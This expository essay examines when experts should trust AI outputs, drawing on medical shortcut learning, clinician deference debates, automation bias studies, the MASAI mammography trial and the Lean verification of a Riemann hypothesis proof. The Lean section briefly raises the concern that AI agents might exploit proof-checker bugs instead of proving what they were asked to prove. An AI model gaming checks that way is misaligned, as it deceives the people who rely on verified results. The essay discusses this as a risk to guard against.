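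On Vandenburgh's view, even the model's correct flags don't give the doctor knowledge, because the model would also have flagged a patient in bed with a broken hip. London's demand for testing would also count against the model if the test were a trial of whether it improves care, because doctors already know who is in bed. A regular link between the mark and the flag, like that in one of Duede's instruments, wouldn't keep the model reliable if the hospital changed its habits. If the hospital began to X-ray all 1,000 patients in bed, the model would flag every one and be right about only 200.

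The model misses all 20 patients who have pneumonia but can stand. This is a moral problem because the shortcut harms them, and they could not be expected to discover it.

The hospital could find the fault without looking inside the model, by testing it separately on patients in bed and patients standing. Within each group the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The same check works on any groups that doctors can already tell apart, even if nobody suspects the mark. A model that still ranks ill patients above healthy ones within each group adds something the doctors didn't know. If a shortcut is correlated with the disease within every group, as in Oh and Jin's example of posture, the hospital would have to alter the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

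## When an expert should defer to a model and when to overrule it

A good test result can justify believing a model's output, but an expert usually has an opinion about the case too, which may conflict with the model's answer. The expert could adopt that answer, combine it with other evidence, or follow a protocol that specifies in advance what to do for each kind of output. The best policy depends on what information the expert has that the model lacks, and on how well people can tell when a model is wrong.

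### Whether a model's answer replaces the expert's own reasons

Philosophers first debated this choice for human authorities. In 2012, Linda Zagzebski argued that once someone recognises an authority on a question, the authority's belief should replace that person's own reasons rather than be added to them. One argument for this view, called preemptionism, is based on track records. If a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no scans and a doctor on 80%, the doctor will do best by always adopting the model's answer, unless the doctor has some way to tell when the model is wrong.

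Opponents of preemptionism, such as Jennifer Lackey, think an authority's word is strong evidence but only part of the evidence a person should consider. They object that preemptionism leaves people unable to reject absurd advice, such as a doctor's instruction to take 4,000 pills an hour.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower version, in which an authority's judgement replaces only the evidence the authority has already considered, because weighing that evidence again would count it twice. Evidence the authority lacks still counts, and so does knowledge from outside the authority's field. For example, a patient could reject advice to take 40,000 pills an hour because swallowing that many is physically impossible.

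Grundmann's argument assumes that the authority has weighed its evidence well, which is risky to assume about a model. The network that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk had asthma among its inputs. A doctor who knew that intensive care had kept such patients alive still had good reason to overrule the network.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to models and sides with the total evidence view. One of Lange's worries is that a doctor who drops their own reasoning for an unexplained answer has nothing to put in its place. Lange would still have users defer to a model of proven superiority unless at least one of four conditions holds:

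- The case lies outside the domain in which testers validated the model.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or model disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the model plausibly did not consider.

In practice this is close to Grundmann's position, since under both the user defers by default, with an exception for new evidence. A doctor who is clearly less accurate than the model on such cases can't invoke Lange's third condition just by disagreeing.

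### When a clinician and a model disagree

In 2020, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens described a dermatologist who diagnoses one skin disease while a model, with similar confidence, indicates another. The dermatologist can't get an explanation from the model. They wrote that deferring could seem reasonable, because the model had probably learned from several experts' opinions, but they doubted that the dermatologist had enough evidence to justify it. A hospital could supply some of that evidence by recording whether the dermatologist or the model was right in past disagreements.

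*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) criticises three general rules for what to do when a doctor and a model disagree: defer to the model, overrule it, or ask another doctor. In the paper's invented example, a model recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. The doctor prefers close monitoring without drugs, partly because the patient is afraid of bleeding. The model's output might lead the doctor to reconsider and choose a short course of treatment, which neither had proposed.

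A model may estimate the risks of clotting and bleeding better than a doctor does, but which risk to take depends on the patient's values. An expert can therefore accept a model's probabilities and still reject its recommendation.

Kempt and Nagel proposed that a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with a model's should get a second doctor's opinion. Pozzi and colleagues object that this takes time, which a patient with a clot may not have, and that the second doctor may suggest yet another treatment. Getting a second opinion on every disagreement would also be expensive, since even a good doctor and a good model can disagree often. The rule also doesn't help when the doctor and the model make the same mistake.

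Laws and guidelines mostly require that a person be able to overrule a model. The European Union's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, but Pozzi and colleagues point out that such provisions don't specify when overruling is appropriate.

### Combining a model's output with other evidence

Probability theory shows how much a model's output should change an expert's mind. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

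where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the patient has the disease than if not.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model flags 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. An ill patient is nine times as likely to be flagged as a healthy one, but there are nine times as many healthy patients. The model therefore flags 90 patients from each group, so a flagged patient has a 50% chance of having the disease.

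The doctor then examines the patient and notices a sign that occurs in 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. If the sign is independent of the flag among both the ill and the healthy, 54 of the 90 flagged ill patients have it, as do 18 of the 90 flagged healthy ones. The odds of disease are now 3:1, a 75% chance.

Suppose instead that the model had this finding among its inputs, used it properly and gave the patient a 50% chance of disease. A doctor who then raises the figure to 75% because of the finding is counting it twice. Likewise, if the model's 50% already reflects how common the disease is in this clinic, the doctor should not adjust it for that again.

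Many findings fall between these extremes. A doctor may hear a crackle in the lungs that was not an input to the model, although its cause was visible on the X-ray the model was given. If, among patients the model flags, the crackle is only 1.5 times as common in those who are ill as in those who are healthy, hearing it raises the chance of illness from 50% to 60%. A hospital can measure that ratio from its own records.

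A simpler way to combine two opinions is to average their probabilities, as *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes in its "peer model". Averaging works tolerably when the doctor and the model have looked at the same evidence, but it moves the estimate far too little when they have looked at different evidence. Suppose each has independent evidence that alone would raise a 10% chance to 50%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the starting odds of 1:9 by 9, so the combined odds are 9:1, or a 90% chance, while the average is still 50%.

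### Broken legs and the record of overruling

In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but that person has a broken leg. Anyone should overrule the formula here, because the injury is easy to verify, the formula doesn't include it, and it by itself makes the trip very unlikely.

Meehl worried that experts would see too many "broken legs", or exceptional facts that justify overruling a model. A doctor's feeling that a patient is more determined than the test results suggest is hard to verify and is weak evidence. Overruling also becomes riskier as models improve, because fewer of their answers are wrong. For example, if an expert reviewing yes-or-no answers reverses 60% of a model's errors but also 10% of its right answers, accuracy rises from 80% to 84% with a weaker model but falls from 90% to 87% with a stronger one.

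| In 1,000 yes-or-no cases | Model 70% accurate | Model 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the expert corrects | 180 | 60 |
| Right answers the expert spoils | 70 | 90 |
| Accuracy after overruling | 81% | 87% |

The same skill raises the weaker model's accuracy by 11 percentage points but lowers the better model's by three. When all errors do equal harm, overruling helps only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases they overrule. If missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm, a doctor may reasonably overrule a model's diagnosis of "healthy" more readily than one of "ill".

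The evidence suggests that experts overrule models too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's 1989 review describes a study by Leli and Filskov in which a formula identified progressive brain damage correctly in 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians were right in 58%. When the clinicians also saw the formula's result, they improved to 75%, but copying it would have been more accurate. In 2018, Hoffman, Kahn and Li reported that managers who more often went against a hiring test's recommendations hired people who left sooner.

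A few people overrule models well. In a 2023 study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 90% did worse. An institution could record each override, its reason and its outcome. With enough cases, it could learn which reasons reflect decisive facts the model lacks, and which people are good at spotting them.

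### Too little reliance and too much

People sometimes reject a model because they have seen it make a mistake. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. Participants who had watched the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. The participants were not specialists working in their own field, so the result may not carry over to doctors.

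In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of the students surveyed agreed that the doctor's judgement should prevail over a well-tested and accurate algorithm. Doctors may act differently. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave general practitioners descriptions of hypothetical patients and estimates from a real cancer-risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave equal weight to the calculator and to their own judgement. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, general practitioners made appropriate referral decisions 63% of the time before seeing an algorithm's estimate and 68% afterwards.

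Other experiments show the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the results.

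| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. As Sánchez points out, a real system would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and no patient's health depended on the radiologists' answers. The comparison also doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without a suggestion.

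In a smaller experiment, ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Readers can therefore go wrong by taking the absence of a prompt as reassurance, as well as by accepting a false prompt.

In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent this harm. In a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions had no added errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the course reduced the harm.

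### Whether people and models do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This suggests that people often can't tell good outputs from bad ones, because an expert who could would do better with a model than either would alone. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than it when the AI was more accurate, as in the table on overruling. They also did worse in decision tasks than in tasks such as writing.

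In a 2023 experiment with 180 radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists read chest X-rays better when given the patient's clinical history, which the model did not have, but on average no better when given the model's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own readings, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either a radiologist or the model than to have a radiologist use the model's prediction.

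An early trial with a language model gave a similar result. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of doctors ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

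Later trials were more encouraging. In 2025, Goh and colleagues reported that GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 doctors by about 6.5 percentage points on questions about how to manage patients. Everett and colleagues (2025) had the doctor and the model make separate diagnoses, then had the model summarize where they agreed and differed. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's diagnosis first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial of live suggestions, concludes that the value of such tools may depend on how they fit into doctors' reasoning as well as on their capability. It also found signs of over-reliance.

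GPT-4 is several generations old, so these trials don't show what doctors would gain from the best models of late 2026. Experts can gain more from a more accurate model, but they also lose more each time they override it without good reason.

### Loss of skill

An expert can overrule a model only if they can still do the task without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied this ability in 2025 at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

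This is a large drop for 19 experienced doctors, but it is weak evidence of lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign colonoscopies to the two periods at random, so the patients or something else at the centres may have changed. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. Sánchez's review found no other direct evidence on the question.

If the loss is real, it counts against Lange's claim that experts keep their skills when they weigh a model's output instead of just adopting it. The AI in these centres only marked places to look, and the doctors still had to judge each one. A hospital that wants its doctors to be able to work without the model may have to schedule some procedures without it and track the results.

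The loss also has to be weighed against the tool's benefit when it is on. In Repici and colleagues' trial of 685 patients, similar AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A centre that almost always uses the AI could find more adenomas overall even if its doctors became somewhat worse at finding them without it.

### A protocol for mammograms

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with using a model's risk score to decide how radiologists would read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis excluded 19 of them.

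The score ran from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what followed from it:

| Risk score | Readers | Help and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One radiologist | Score only |
| 8–9 | One radiologist | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two radiologists | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
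| Top 1% of mammograms | Two radiologists | As for 10, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive |

Radiologists read each mammogram before seeing the model's marks, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The protocol set the number of readers, the order in which they saw the evidence, and the default action for the highest scores, but the radiologists decided whether to recall a woman for more tests. Nine-tenths of mammograms had one reader and a tenth had two, an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer. The actual reduction, which also counts meetings about difficult cases, was 44%.

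*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported protocol | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
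| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial mainly aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new protocol is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The margin was 20% more interval cancers, or a ratio of 1.20. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, so the protocol passed, though narrowly.

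The ratio does not prove that the protocol reduces interval cancers by 12%, because its confidence interval includes 1 (no difference) and extends to an 18% increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with the protocol and 93 without it. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap of 11 or more about 40% of the time. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports the 12% reduction as established. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* more accurately calls it nonsignificant.

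The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but the increase comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, or roughly 75 extra cancers, compared with 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years of follow-up. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

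MASAI tested the protocol as a whole, so it can't show how much of the result came from the scores, the marks or the instruction to recall. It also doesn't justify leaving mammograms to a model, because at least one radiologist read every one. Gommers makes the same point in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, however, cancer detection was non-inferior when AI replaced one of two radiologists and when AI read alone, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

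A fixed protocol avoids some of the errors people make when they decide case by case whether to trust a model, but its thresholds apply only to one version of that model. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that this version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening in Norway, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The new version seems better, because more of these cancers would get a second reader, but a clinic that installs it is not using quite the protocol that the trial tested. The clinic should check how many mammograms now score 10 and how many cancers score lower.

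## When an output can be checked without trusting the model

An expert who can check an answer directly doesn't have to decide whether to trust the model that produced it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them in a minute. If the product is right, the answer is correct, whether it came from a mathematician, an unreliable model or a lucky guess.

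### Why a sound check makes the record irrelevant

Suppose a model's answers are right with probability p, and a check passes every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. Among the answers that pass, the share that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) · f).

A sound check never passes a wrong answer, so f is 0 and every answer that passes is right, however often the model is wrong. If the check passes 5% of wrong answers (f = 5%), the model's record matters. Answers that pass are then right 99% of the time if the model is right 90% of the time (p = 90%), but only 69% of the time if it is right 10% of the time (p = 10%).

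A check that accepts even a few wrong answers is also risky when a model can keep trying. If each wrong answer has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 will pass. An automated search can exploit a weak check much as an attacker exploits a weak model.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeta function is closely connected to the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the hypothesis with the company's model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in a language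 called Lean.

Maier adds that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. That record would normally be a strong reason for doubt. Reading the proof at ten seconds a line would take more than 20 working years, so no one could check it that way. But the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

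Lean, which appeared in 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), lets people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Software expands the proof to spell out every step. A small program called the kernel then accepts each step only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms, definitions or results already accepted.

For a reader to believe a theorem on this basis, four things have to be true. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, had set them out as questions eight days before the proof appeared. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four:

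1. **Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?** The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof.
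3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
4. **Is the raw proof valid?** Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers written in different programming languages. They worked from an exported file, out of reach of any malicious code in the original.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The list of axioms matters because Lean lets authors add their own, including one that assumes the result to be proved. Rubinstein used Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks. Andrew Sutherland at MIT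 and others ran their own checks.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same statements, and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run by Rubinstein's team.

### What experts still have to confirm

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because it also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

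People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited n to multiples of 4, Lean would accept a proof based on an argument Fermat found in the seventeenth century.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily be misled.

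Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem in algebra, the definitions alone take about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because it uses definitions that experts had already examined.

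### What everyone still has to trust

Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and the disproof contained an invalid expression in that part. A week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug.

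In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) used this episode to question the value of independent checkers, and knew of no case of one catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, Lean's creator, de Moura, reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second checker helps, though the errors were found by deliberately searching for bugs, not in a proof that someone believed.

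Lean now also comes with checkers that have themselves been formally verified. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof, which Claude also helped find. That result doesn't depend on trusting Claude alone, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and checkers written by other people also accepted the Riemann proof.

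Users still have to trust set theory and the software that turns a checker's code into a running program. Con-ron, a translation of the checker con-leche into another programming language, reduces the second risk because the same fault is unlikely to affect both versions. Another concern was that AI agents might exploit a bug instead of proving what they were asked to prove. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an agent try this unless told to.

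A bug outside Lean's kernel can mislead someone who only glances at the screen. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) shows Lean displaying blue ticks beside a nonsensical proof because of a fault in how it handled text. If several kernels accept an exported proof, that is much stronger evidence than a tick on one screen.

The Riemann proof passed all these checks before anyone had written a complete version for people to read. Rubinstein's working guide, 265 pages long by 22 November, reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but did not fully prove any of them. Humphreys had contrasted opaque computer processes with proofs that a mathematician can follow line by line. The Riemann proof was still largely opaque to mathematicians, but they had excellent reason to believe the theorem.

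### Outputs that are harder to check

Few experts get outputs that a computer can check from start to finish. A legal citation comes fairly close, because a lawyer can look up the case and confirm that it exists and supports the point. The lawyer also has to check whether a later court overruled the decision. Looking up the cases a model lists won't reveal an important case it left out.

**Code** can be run against tests, but the tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Years of use don't reveal every error either. *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing* (Yamashita, 2026) found 17 apparently unreported bugs in a long-established programming language. The language's main data structure passed 3 million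 test operations without an error, and the bugs were in less central code around it. If a model writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

A laboratory can test a predicted protein structure by making the protein and measuring its shape. This check doesn't depend on the model, but it requires much of the work that the prediction was supposed to save. It also has some error, since measurements of the same protein in two crystal forms can disagree. Even if the predicted shape is correct, establishing what the protein does in a living cell takes further experiments.

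A biopsy can confirm some diagnoses, but for many others the doctor can only see how the patient responds to treatment. A misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway, because the illness passes or the treatment also works for the disease they actually have. Doctors also tend to order confirmatory tests for patients they think are ill, so if the doctor and the model both miss a disease, the error may go undetected.

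A long-range forecast has to be used before anyone can check it against the outcome. Even afterwards, a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the model is. Suppose one model gives an event in 2036 an 80% chance and another gives it 60%. If the event happens, that favours the first model by odds of only 4 to 3. An expert can check the data and arithmetic behind a forecast today, but the forecast can be badly wrong even if both are right.

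### What checking costs

Suppose a task costs H to do by hand and a model's answer costs C to check. An expert who checks every answer, and does the task by hand whenever the model is wrong, spends on average

C + (1 − p) · H,

ignoring the price of the model. This is less than H whenever p is greater than C/H. If a lawyer needs two hours to find a suitable case but only six minutes to check one, the model saves time on average as long as it is right more than 5% of the time. A radiologist who can check a model only by reading the whole scan again has C equal to H, and saves no time however accurate the model is. With a sound check, a model's record therefore affects how much work it saves, but not whether to believe an answer that passes.

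Even fully automatic checks can require a lot of computing power. Xena's writer tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on an ordinary machine and ran out of memory, then succeeded on one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current way of using external checkers won't work for the libraries of a billion lines or more that some people are proposing.

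In the sciences, testing may already be limiting what researchers gain from AI. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

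Checking AI's output takes up some of the time that AI saves. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the online panels used for recruitment may have included too many frequent AI users. The survey also can't show that AI caused the backlogs, which could have grown because laboratories had less money or staff. Still, one would expect backlogs to grow if ideas became easier to produce but no easier to test.

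*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its output for about a third of their requests, and they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The figure excludes checks made outside the chat, such as running the code or looking up a paper, so the scientists may have checked some of the other outputs too.

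### Whether the gap with open-ended work is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Some gap is likely because developers can train a model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, which is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm. Models may therefore improve fastest on tasks where experts can check the output and so least need to trust the model.

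Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished papers on AI, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and computers for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. But the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

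The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They also spent less than half their budget for model use. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

This study covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. All three people who proposed the "growing chasm" also worked on the study. However, anonymous peer review, the usual alternative, is not very reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a major AI conference had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have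 been rejected in a second review. A developer could therefore submit many weak papers and publicise the one that was accepted.

METR's tests also suggest that models do worse on tasks that are hard to score than on those with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on both kinds of task.

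There is therefore fairly good evidence for a gap, but weaker evidence that it is growing. Kirgis and colleagues tested models from one period, which can't reveal a trend, and there is no common scale for comparing progress on a proof and on a research question. Progress on open-ended work is also harder to measure, so some of it may go unnoticed. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations regularly with newer models, which would at least show how quickly models are improving at open-ended work.
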